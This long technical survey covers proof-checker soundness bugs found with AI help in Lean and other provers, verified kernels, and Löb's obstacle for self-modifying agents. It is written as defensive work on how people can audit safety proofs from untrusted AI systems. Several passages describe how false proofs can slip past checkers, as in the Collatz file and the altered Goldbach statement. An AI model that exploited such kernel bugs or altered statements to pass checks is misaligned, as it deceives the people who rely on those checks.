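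Paulson responded in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a "monstrous" one tomorrow. As the title suggests, he objects to how much Lean's kernel contains. Readers on Hacker News took him to be arguing that only systems that store proofs seem to need so much in the kernel, and to be asking whether Lean and Rocq could manage with less.

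Some of those readers defended the larger kernels. HOL Light's kernel evaluates almost nothing, so every calculation in a proof has to go through its basic rules step by step. People who use Lean and Rocq as programming languages want definitions that run and a checker that runs them. Another reader replied that Isabelle also exports programs, without storing proofs.

Paulson's criticism applies to Lean's design more than to dependent type theory. A proposal on the Lean Zulip would move the construction of nested types out of the proof kernel and into code that builds each one from simpler inductive types. The kernel would only check the result, so a bug in that code would cause an error message, as a similar bug does in HOL.

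### More bugs in the same summer

On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug affected opaque definitions, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. The proof kernel did not check these values for stray variables. According to Lean's release notes, a malicious program could exploit this only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The recommended procedure with comparator was safe.

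In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs, which the company's internal models had found. The security firm Trail of Bits found another one while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review tool. Here are all six, with a defence that catches each:

| Faulty component | Where it is | What catches a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Check for stray variables in opaque definitions | proof kernel | comparator |
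| Nested inductive types | proof kernel | an up-to-date nanoda |
| Stored results of equality tests | proof kernel | nanoda |
| Test of whether a term is a proposition | proof kernel | probably Lean4Lean |
| Count of references to an object in memory | Lean's runtime | nanoda |
| Function that extracts part of a string | compiled code | the list of axioms used |

The fault in the equality tests shows how subtle such bugs can be. Lean's test never accepts two different expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejects two that are equal. For example, it might accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. To save time, the kernel stored its results and combined them, so its result for a = c depended on what it had tested earlier. According to Lean's release notes, the fix was to store each result separately.

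*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in a Lean string function. Lean has an option to run compiled code during a proof and accept the answer as an axiom. In rare cases, the function's compiled version disagreed with its logical definition, and this contradiction made Fermat's Last Theorem provable in a few lines. The proof kernel worked correctly. Lean lists the extra axiom among those the theorem depends on, so anyone who checks the list can see that the proof relies on the compiler.

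Lean's August release also fixed soundness bugs in the handling of universe levels, reserved names and the module system, but ordinary mathematical mistakes look like the larger problem so far. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena reports that three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

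### What bug counts say about foundations

A raw count of soundness bugs can't establish one Hacker News commenter's claim that Lean has had more of them than any other proof assistant because of its advanced features. Lean is widely used, with more than 250,000 installations by June 2026 according to its developers, so more people can run into bugs and attackers have more reason to look for them. AI also helped find all six bugs in the table. If nobody has used a comparable model to search for bugs in HOL Light, its shorter list is little evidence of how many remain.

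Stérin reported in March 2026 that Claude had found soundness bugs in Rocq too. In 2020, the developers of MetaRocq, a formalization of Rocq inside Rocq, had already estimated that people found about one critical bug in Rocq a year.

A checker for a simple logic can still have bugs. In another Hacker News discussion, a commenter sceptical of comparing rates of reported bugs noted that people had found bugs in a couple of Metamath checkers, although these do little more than substitute symbols.

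Isabelle's 2015 fault was in its check for circular definitions. Isabelle lets users define one constant, such as the plus sign, separately for different types. The check did not follow dependencies through type definitions, so a constant could depend on a type that depended on that constant. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that this led to a contradiction. HOL Light's logic doesn't have this kind of overloading, so the fault came from a feature that Isabelle had added to simple type theory. Isabelle had another soundness fault in 2025.

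Which components in the table had bugs is better evidence than how many bugs there were. The bugs in the reference counter and the string function have nothing to do with dependent types, and a HOL system written in the same language could have had both. HOL Light's kernel must also reject definitions with stray variables, so it could have had Hulin's bug. The other three bugs are in code that HOL Light's kernel does not need, because it has no nested inductive types, does not evaluate types to compare them, and does not treat proofs as terms that need special rules.

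The choice of foundation affects the risk of accepting a false theorem, because it affects how much code could let one through if it had a bug. The size of this effect is unknown. A fair way to measure it would be to give the same AI model the same budget to attack each proof kernel, including the runtime underneath.

### Independent checkers

The standard defence against a bug in one checker is to run a second. If errors occurred at random, two checkers would rarely make the same one, but an attacker can put a separate trick for each checker into a single proof, as happened in the Collatz file. De Moura still counts that case as evidence for using independent checkers, because the false proof needed two bugs instead of one. He adds that users need the latest version of each checker.

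Checkers can also share bugs. Nanoda had the same bug as Lean in its test for whether a term is a proposition. Lean4Lean had the bug with nested types because its code for inductive types was ported from Lean's. A checker gives more protection if its developers work from the rules of the logic without copying another program.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject. Lean Kernel Arena's page on "sonanoda" reports that this checker rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of 102 good ones. But sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda, so it may well share nanoda's undiscovered bugs. Kiota is a Rust checker written from scratch, and it derives some facts instead of reading them from the exported proof. Lean Kernel Arena's page on "kiota" shows no wrong answers, although kiota declined to give a verdict on five tests,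 including a large proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Kiota took 37 minutes to check Mathlib.

This defence requires a proof that another program can read. Weber warned that an Isabelle theory file is not in itself a machine-checked proof. A theory can contain programs that run when Isabelle loads it, so an auditor who receives one from an untrusted AI system has to worry about what those programs do to Isabelle. An exported Lean proof avoids this problem because it can be checked without running the code that produced it. Anyone who had one could therefore check it again after Lean's developers fixed the July and August bugs.

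### Checkers with their own proofs

The checker can also be verified. This work began earliest and has gone furthest for HOL, whose small kernel makes verification easier. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* proves that HOL's inference rules are sound and consistent, including the rules for defining new types and constants and the three axioms of HOL Light. It also verifies a proof kernel based on HOL Light's and written in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. Candle, a later proof assistant built on this work, extends the guarantee to its machine code. The proofs were checked in HOL4, which is unverified.

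MetaRocq includes a verified type checker for most of Rocq's core language. Its developers proved that the checker accepts a term only if the typing rules allow it. They had to assume that evaluation in Rocq's logic always terminates, and they did not verify the check that each recursive function terminates. The checker also doesn't support some features of the full system.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean has the same aim for Lean. When the Collatz bug appeared, Lean4Lean's consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura believes that anyone who tried to complete the proof would have found the bug.

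By October 2026 Lean had a proof checker with a finished consistency proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces this checker, con-leche. Under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, Claude wrote con-leche and proved that whenever it accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a model in set theory in which all of them hold. False has no proof in such a model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False if it runs as written and the set theory is consistent.

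The verified checker is also fast, executing 31 per cent fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel on Mathlib and checking the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. This weakens the argument that a dependent type theory's kernel is too complicated to trust. HOL's kernel is still much easier to read, but con-leche's users can rely on the theorem instead of reading the code.

The obvious worry about an AI system proving a checker correct is that Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, had accepted false proofs a few months earlier. Other kernels can also check the AI system's proof. The Arena's tests include the con-leche development, which kiota accepts in under three minutes. A false consistency proof would go undetected only if every kernel run on it accepted it.

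### Bugs beneath and above the proof kernel

A verified checker still depends on a compiler, a runtime and a processor. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an experiment with lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. A Claude agent ran it on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent found a memory error present in every version of Lean's runtime, and a way to make the unverified archive parser stop responding.

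A proof checker can also inherit errors from the software it depends on. Lean uses a library called GMP for very large numbers, and bugs in older versions of GMP can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version and limits the size of the numbers that its kernel will compute. Kubota quotes Wenzel as saying that no LCF-style prover has ever been completely correct, with HOL Light's dependence on the programming language OCaml as an example. One Hacker News commenter remembered a bug in the C compiler GCC that made MiniSat, a widely used solver, report that a solvable problem had no solution.

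To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so a bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to affect both checkers in the same way. Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and Lean4Lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

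An auditor checking a safety proof from an AI system would use these checkers together with comparator, which confirms that the theorem is the one the auditor asked for. Comparator could not catch the Collatz bug, because the statement was the right one and the proof was wrong. Adding more checkers doesn't help if the trusted copy of the statement is wrong.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He deliberately replaced the equation with one that uses truncated subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for 20, because 3 + 3 − 20 is zero in Lean's natural numbers. All six kernel checks in a December 2026 test correctly accepted the proof of this altered statement.

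## What a foundation can prove about itself

The consistency proof for con-leche, Lean's verified checker, assumes that a set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind always remains, because no consistent foundation can prove its own consistency. People can accept this limit, since they may have other reasons to trust a foundation. The limit is a bigger problem for an AI system that replaces its own software, or its own proof checker, only after proving that the replacement is reliable.

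### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A theory proves a sentence if the sentence follows from the theory's axioms, and it is consistent if it does not prove False. Suppose T is a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T does not prove the sentence "T is consistent". ZFC, HOL and Lean's type theory all meet these conditions, so switching between them does not avoid this limit.

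Löb's theorem is more general. Write □φ for the sentence "T proves φ". Then:

```
if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ
```

The sentence □φ → φ expresses trust in T's proofs of φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if T proves φ. When φ is False, the sentence means that T is consistent. T can therefore prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

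Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory proves this implication, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

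*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named the resulting difficulty the "Löbian obstacle". *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives it for a simple agent that has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a purported proof in T that it is at least as good as the default. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default.

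The argument also works for the three-state machine. A controller counts as safe if it keeps the chance of harm within three steps at or below 0.003 for every model in the class. Always pausing is safe, but run-and-repair is not, because its worst case is 0.00396. Suppose version 1 of an AI system installs only controllers that it has proved safe, with always pausing as the default. Version 1 considers handing over to version 2, which follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.

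1. Version 1 may hand over only if T proves that every controller version 2 might install is safe.
2. By inspecting version 2's code, version 1 can prove that version 2 will install either the default or a controller that T proves safe.
3. The default is easy to prove safe. For the others, version 1 needs T to prove "if T proves that c is safe, then c is safe" for every controller c.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it also proves that every controller is safe. But T proves that run-and-repair is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent.

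Version 1 therefore cannot approve a successor that uses the same rule and the same theory. This machine has only four controllers that ignore the past, so version 1 could check each of them itself. A more capable successor might have too many options for version 1 to check. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) accordingly want a theory of trust to cover cases where an agent cannot predict what its successor will do.

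Adding the missing trust as an axiom would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary ZFC cannot trust its next version like this, so it presses the button now.

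### Ordering the foundations

One theory has greater consistency strength than another if it proves the other consistent. The main foundations, from weakest to strongest, are:

```
HOL without infinity < HOL < ZFC < Lean's type theory < Mizar's set theory
```

One can show that HOL is consistent by interpreting its types as the natural numbers, the set of all subsets of the natural numbers, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. ZFC proves that some set is large enough to contain all of these, but HOL cannot prove that one of its own types is large enough to contain all the others.

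Logicians use inaccessible cardinals to measure the strength of theories stronger than ZFC. A cardinal is the size of a set. A finite set has only finitely many subsets, and combining finitely many finite sets gives another finite set, so neither operation produces an infinite set. An inaccessible cardinal κ is an uncountable cardinal that the same two operations cannot reach from smaller sets. A set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and combining fewer than κ such sets gives another set smaller than κ. The sets built up below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

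Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that the type theory behind Coq, with a form of the axiom of choice, can interpret ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Mario Carneiro later constructed a model of Lean's theory in set theory, using such cardinals to interpret Lean's universes. According to *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026), a type theory of this kind with n + 2 universes and choice interprets ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Each Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so Lean is about as strong as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Mizar is stronger because it assumes Tarski's axiom, which provides an inaccessible cardinal above every set.

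Carneiro has proved that Lean's theory, without the axiom of choice, can prove that ZF is consistent, using only two of the universes above `Prop` and assuming only the law of excluded middle. Before this result, it was natural to expect that Lean's theory without choice would be much weaker than ZF. Carneiro's proof takes about 2,000 lines of Lean.

### What the ordering means for specifications

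Even HOL is strong enough for most world models, and greater consistency strength does not make a specification easier to write or read. A stronger foundation also assumes more. A contradiction in HOL would carry over to ZFC and Lean, but one that depended on inaccessible cardinals might not affect HOL.

Two theories of equal strength can prove different theorems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, but it proves a falsehood. An auditor who accepts set theory therefore needs a better reason to believe a Lean proof than Lean's consistency.

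Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, if each sentence has its usual translation into both systems. They write of "infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals, but each of their proofs uses only a finite number. Sets of natural numbers can encode real numbers, so the bound of 0.004 for the three-state machine can be stated in this language. An auditor who accepts this set theory can therefore accept a Lean proof of the bound. The result does not cover sentences about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, which could include a claim about every conceivable controller of a water tank.

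### Verifying HOL inside HOL

Gödel's theorem rules out a complete self-verification, but a partial one can still find most of the mistakes that programmers make. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, proved two results about HOL in HOL Light itself:

```
HOL proves:                    HOL without infinity is consistent
HOL with a new axiom proves:   HOL is consistent
```

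The axiom of infinity states that HOL's basic type of individuals, `ind`, is infinite. Without it, one can interpret `ind` as a set with one element. Every type built from `ind` and `bool` is then finite, and all these types together fit inside any infinite set. Full HOL has an infinite set, so it has room for them. With the axiom, the types grow without limit, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold them all. The new axiom asserts that such a set exists. ZF proves this too, and the new axiom is much weaker than assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

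Harrison modelled HOL Light's proof kernel, then about 400 lines of code, in detail, but left out the rules for definitions. To answer the objection that such proofs are pointless, he looked at past bugs. Almost all of them involved renaming variables, and they caused contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. Verifying the weaker logic, which lacks that axiom, therefore covers the code that had gone wrong. A second system, in this case Isabelle/HOL, can recheck the consistency proof, as with con-leche.

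Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *HOL with Definitions*, extended this work to the rules for defining new types and constants, and replaced Harrison's new axiom with an explicit assumption in the theorems that need it. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, the later journal version, separates soundness from consistency. Soundness means that, in every model, the inference rules derive only true statements from true statements. HOL can prove that its own rules are sound because soundness does not imply that a model exists. If HOL could also prove that a model exists, its consistency would follow, but Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, later added overloaded definitions, the feature behind Isabelle's 2015 soundness fault.

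### Reflection for systems that replace themselves

An AI system that accepts a successor's proofs needs to get from "φ has a proof" to φ itself. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, wrote a tool for HOL4 that produces theorems of this form:

```
μ is inaccessible and larger than ind ⟹
    (HOL proves ⌜φ⌝ ⟹ φ)
```

The corner brackets mark φ as a piece of syntax, and μ is a type that φ must not mention. By the earlier soundness theorem, a provable φ is true in every model of HOL. The tool builds a model inside μ and proves that φ has the same meaning there as outside, so φ is true outside too. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, reports that the hardest part was HOL's type variables, a problem that earlier theoretical work had not revealed. A constant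 can appear at many types, and the model has to interpret each instance correctly.

The assumption about μ is the price of avoiding Löb's theorem. The proof of φ may use only HOL's ordinary axioms, so a successor could not assume an inaccessible type in order to trust its own successor. Fallenstein and Kumar solve this with a series of assumptions. Let L(t) mean roughly that there are t inaccessible sizes, each larger than the last. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of an operating system, and any updates it permits, will behave safely for t updates. They prove:

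```
if HOL proves ⌜∀t. L(t) ⟹ Safe(t, v)⌝,
then ∀t. L(t + 1) ⟹ Safe(t, v)
```

The operating system installs v only if v comes with the proof in the first line. Trusting that proof takes one more inaccessible size, but v has one fewer update to cover, so the two changes cancel. Version v can apply the same rule to its own successor, with no fixed limit on the number of updates. The designers still have to assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this assumption holds in a model built from ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of inaccessible cardinal. *Vingean Reflection*, a short list of open problems, includes this approach, called model polymorphism, among those that also avoid the endless delay in pressing the button.

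### Chains of weaker theories

An agent can also trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven replacements the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this approach unsatisfactory.

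They consider another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, and each theory proves that the next is right about claims of a restricted form. These are claims that a computer-checkable property, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", holds for every t. Many safety properties have this form, and an agent that uses the sequence can justify any number of replacements.

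The choice of foundation matters most for the descending chain, because a stronger foundation lets the chain start from a higher level. Lean's universes provide such a chain in principle, since Lean with enough universes can prove that Lean with fewer universes is consistent. HOL has no universes to give up, so its users have to add assumptions like L(t).

### Trust based on probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski and colleagues give first results for agents that maximise expected utility. If an agent chooses its response to every possible observation at once, and only its outward behaviour affects its utility, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a successor.

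An agent that decides on one response at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red this time too. To prove that this agent will not want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such traps never occur, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Using probability does not automatically prevent the endless delay either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system had the same problem in almost the same form.

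Because the agent's trust does not come from a formal proof, this approach does not depend on the choice of foundation, but it also provides no certificate that an outside auditor could check.

### A fixed checker outside the system

An AI system does not need self-trust if it may change everything except the program that approves its changes. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that requires a proof that each update is safe and a simple check that the update mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. People have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its logic can be trusted. They can do this in a stronger theory or by their own judgement, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent it.

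*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, which can propose changes to a system along with proofs for a small trusted "gate" to check. In one demonstration, a programming language can change its own rules if a Lean proof shows that existing programs keep their results. The gate accepts a rule that treats a number applied to other numbers as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, but rejects one that doubles every numerical result.

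An AI system that starts with a slow, primitive proof checker could later replace it with a faster one for the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar point to Milawa, a proof assistant that lets users replace its whole proof checker if they prove that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. Users don't have to prove that the old checker is consistent, because the new one adds no theorems. For the same reason, an AI system couldn't use this method to adopt a logic that proves more. Amin's demonstration goes further by letting the system change a gate's rules if another gate one level up approves, though Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

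A fixed checker can use any of the three foundations, which differ here mainly in how much code people have to trust at the start.

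## Specialised modelling languages and translation between foundations

A team has two ways to avoid committing to one foundation. It can write specifications in a small specialised language defined inside a general foundation, or it can choose a foundation now and translate its work later.

### Shallow and deep embedding

Linear temporal logic is a language for describing sequences of states. Its operator G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". For the three-state machine, consider the formula

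```
G (H → X H)
```

It means that harm is permanent. If the machine is in H at one step, it is also in H at the next. The earlier specification relied on this to treat "in H at step three" as equivalent to "harm within three steps".

An embedding defines such a language inside a general foundation. In a shallow embedding, a formula is just a predicate on sequences of states (traces), and the operators are functions that turn predicates into new ones. In Lean:

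```
abbrev Trace := Nat → State

def X (φ : Trace → Prop) : Trace → Prop := fun t => φ (fun k => t (k + 1))
def G (φ : Trace → Prop) : Trace → Prop := fun t => ∀ n, φ (fun k => t (n + k))
```

Here H stands for the predicate `fun t => t 0 = .H`. For a trace t, the formula expands to `∀ n, t n = .H → t (n + 1) = .H`. This is an ordinary Lean statement, so all of Lean's tactics apply to it.

In a deep embedding, formulas are data:

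```
inductive Formula where
  | atom   : State → Formula
  | imp    : Formula → Formula → Formula
  | next   : Formula → Formula
  | always : Formula → Formula
```

The example becomes `.always (.imp (.atom .H) (.next (.atom .H)))`, and a separate recursive function defines which traces satisfy it. This takes more work, but it allows proofs by induction about all formulas. For example, a formula without `always` and with at most n nested uses of `next` depends only on the first n + 1 states, so a monitor that has seen those states can evaluate it. The shallow embedding cannot express this theorem, because any predicate on traces counts as a formula there and has no operators to count. A proof that a model checker handles every formula correctly needs a deep embedding for the same reason.

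The shallow version is more flexible for writing specifications. An author can constrain the level of a water tank by writing `level < 100`, whereas the deep version first needs a new constructor for numerical comparisons. Vin and Miller (2025) therefore make the main definition in *LeanLTL* shallow. In one example, they model the queues of cars at two traffic lights and prove that exactly one light is green at any time and that each turns green infinitely often. They also embed standard temporal logic deeply, translate its formulas into shallow ones, and prove that the same traces satisfy a formula and its translation.

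LeanLTL also covers finite traces, such as a log that ends when the machine is switched off. The last state has no next state, so X has two versions. Strong next is false in the last state, and weak next is true. A log that ends in H therefore violates G (H → X H) with strong next but may satisfy it with weak next, so a reader has to know which version the author chose.

Simple type theory is expressive enough for both deep and shallow embeddings. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) defines a modal logic, a relative of temporal logic, in Isabelle/HOL using one deep and two shallow embeddings, and automatic tools prove that the three versions agree. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends the method to a logic with quantifiers. Such a proof can expose a mistake in one definition, but not a misunderstanding that the author repeated in all of them.

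### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a specialised language for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden jumps. It describes a system as a program built from these parts:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | set x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | set x to any real number |
| `?Q` | continue only if Q is true |
| `α; β` | run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | run either α or β |
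| `α*` | repeat α any number of times |
| `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | let x follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains that the meaning of a program α is the set of pairs of states where α can lead from the first to the second. The formula [α]P is true if P holds after every possible run of α.

Suppose the water tank holds 100 litres and its controller acts at least once a minute. It may close the valve only when the level L is at most 90. The claim that the tank never overflows is:

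```
L ≤ 100 → [( r := *; ?(0 ≤ r ∧ r ≤ 3);
             ((?(L ≤ 90); v := 0) ∪ v := 4);
             t := 0; {L′ = r − v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1} )*] L ≤ 100
```

Each pass through the loop picks an inflow r, sets the outflow v to 0 or 4, and lets up to a minute go by. If the valve is closed, the level starts at 90 or less and rises by at most 3 litres. If it is open, the level falls. Every pass therefore preserves L ≤ 100, which proves the claim.

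The conditions after the & sign are easy to misuse. If the author adds L ≤ 100 there, the model excludes every run in which the tank overflows. The claim is then true for any controller, even one that never opens the valve.

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant built for this logic. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses it for a self-driving vehicle that follows waypoints, with the same loop of a control step followed by continuous motion. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies it to a car with a neural controller.

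In *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic* (2017), Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues proved that the logic is sound. This is a theorem about all formulas and programs, so it requires a deep embedding. To increase confidence, they formalised the result in both Isabelle/HOL (*Differential Dynamic Logic*) and Rocq (*Coq dL*), and each version includes a proof checker. Bohrer's page *KeYmaera X Verification* reports that an extension of this work has rechecked safety proofs exported from KeYmaera X. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how Bohrer and others generated machine code from a verified model and ran it on a small ground robot.

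The claim about the tank is therefore not tied to Isabelle or Rocq, and a team that writes it can choose between them later. Lean may become a third option, since *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) cites dLean, a Lean formalization by Enes and Prebet. A shallow embedding does not leave the choice of prover open. *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019) uses one in Isabelle and derives its own versions of the logic's rules, but its claims are Isabelle statements and would need to be translated for another prover.

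This independence limits what the language can express. Hybrid programs allow arbitrary choices but have no probabilities, so they cannot express a bound on the chance that a valve sticks and the tank overflows.

### ARIA's common substrate

ARIA wants a more general language, which Ammann calls a "meta-ontology" in the 2026 programme thesis. It would be a common substrate in which people can define specialised modelling languages and combine models written in them. She argues that building in any single existing language would limit the applications from the start. Her most ambitious comparison is with the relational model that Edgar Codd introduced for databases in 1970, on which others built SQL.

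Ammann hopes to use category theory, which studies objects, the maps between them and how those maps compose. Electronic circuits, hybrid automata and the syntax trees of programs can be treated as diagrams of parts connected under specific rules, so one theory of diagrams might cover them all. ARIA plans to deliver a reference definition with a formal semantics, operators for combining models, a storage format that supports version control and a library of theorems about composition.

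One result already shows what such theorems can do. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, with funding from ARIA, study systems built from components. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If u(s, i) is the next state after input i, and v(s) is the visible output, the component must satisfy:

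```
safe(s) ∧ assumed(i)  ⇒  safe(u(s, i))
safe(s)               ⇒  guaranteed(v(s))
```

An engineer connecting several components only has to check that their guarantees, together with any assumptions about the outside world, imply each component's assumptions. The proofs about individual components stay as they are.

Their main example replaces the yes-or-no condition "safe" with a number. A Lyapunov function is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and it shrinks as the system returns to that state. Let x be the difference between a tank's level and its target, and let a be a disturbance in the inflow. Suppose the controller makes x′ = −x + a. With V = x², we get

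```
V′ = 2x(−x + a) ≤ a² − V
```

because 2xa ≤ x² + a². Without a disturbance V shrinks towards zero, and a small disturbance can only keep it slightly above zero.

Now let this tank feed a second one, whose deviation y satisfies y′ = −y + x. The same calculation gives (y²)′ ≤ x² − y². Adding the two inequalities gives (x² + y²)′ ≤ a² − y², which no longer shows that x settles down, because the second tank's dependence on x has cancelled the first tank's decay. Using W = y²/2 for the second tank solves the problem:

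```
W′ ≤ x²/2 − W,   so   (V + W)′ ≤ a² − V/2 − W
```

Capucci and Myers use a function they call the "slack" to track how much decay each connection uses up. The combined system is stable if enough decay remains.

Their framework also lets the available actions depend on what a machine displays, so "repair" can be available only when the three-state machine displays D. They leave practical implementation and more general properties of behaviour over time to future work. *Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras* (2026) develops a related categorical theory for systems whose state can jump.

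Category theory organises the models, but a proof assistant still needs a logic for checking claims about them. Ammann lists dependent type theory and small proof kernels among the work to build on, and describes stored theorems as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", but does not choose a checker or axioms. The choice affects how easily people can use the substrate. Actions that depend on a display are easier to express in Lean than in HOL. Some of Capucci and Myers's constructions range over whole collections of categories, which can be too large to be sets in ZFC without universes. (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are interchangeable in diagrams but not in Lean. A reader who only wants to check a claim about one tank might have to learn a good deal of category theory first.

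### From HOL Light to Rocq

In *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, Blanqui and Gontard (2026) translated HOL Light libraries with more than 20,000 theorems of logic and analysis into Rocq. The tool Hol2dk extracts the proofs and writes them in Dedukti, a framework that can represent the rules and proofs of many logics. Lambdapi then converts the result to Rocq. HOL Light's proofs include steps as small as renaming variables, so the translated analysis library takes up 91 GB. Rocq can check it in 21 hours on a fast laptop processor, or in several days if the files also import the Mathematical Components libraries.

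The logic itself is fairly easy to translate because Rocq's is richer. The translation needs three axioms: that functions are equal if they give the same output for every input, that propositions are equal if they imply each other, and a form of the axiom of choice. These axioms were inconsistent with old versions of Rocq, and the developers changed Rocq's logic partly to allow them.

Definitions are harder to translate. HOL Light constructs the real numbers from certain functions on the natural numbers, and a direct translation copies this construction into Rocq as a new type. Rocq already has its own real numbers, so users can't apply the translated theorems to them.

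The solution is to align the definitions. HOL Light introduces each type and constant with a few equations, and later theorems depend only on these. Rocq's own version of a type or constant can therefore replace HOL Light's once somebody proves that it satisfies the same equations. For the real numbers, Blanqui and Gontard used the theorem that any two complete ordered fields have the same structure. For simple recursive functions, they wrote a tactic that worked in 71 of 72 cases, sometimes with extra help. The alignments take about 8,000 lines.

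Definitions with the same name may differ between libraries. The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length in HOL Light, but its largest coordinate in absolute value in MathComp-Analysis. The vector (3, 4) therefore has norm 5 in HOL Light and 4 in MathComp-Analysis, and would exceed a safety limit of 4 only in HOL Light. Blanqui and Gontard had to define the Euclidean norm in Rocq. Their translated theorems about ℝⁿ still use a type with n members in place of the number n, and the dimension is 1 if that type is infinite.

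Translating from Rocq to HOL Light is much harder. HOL Light needs explicit proofs for calculations that Rocq does automatically, and the translator must eliminate universes and dependent types. Nobody knows how to do this in general, though it can be done in some cases.

### From Rocq to Lean

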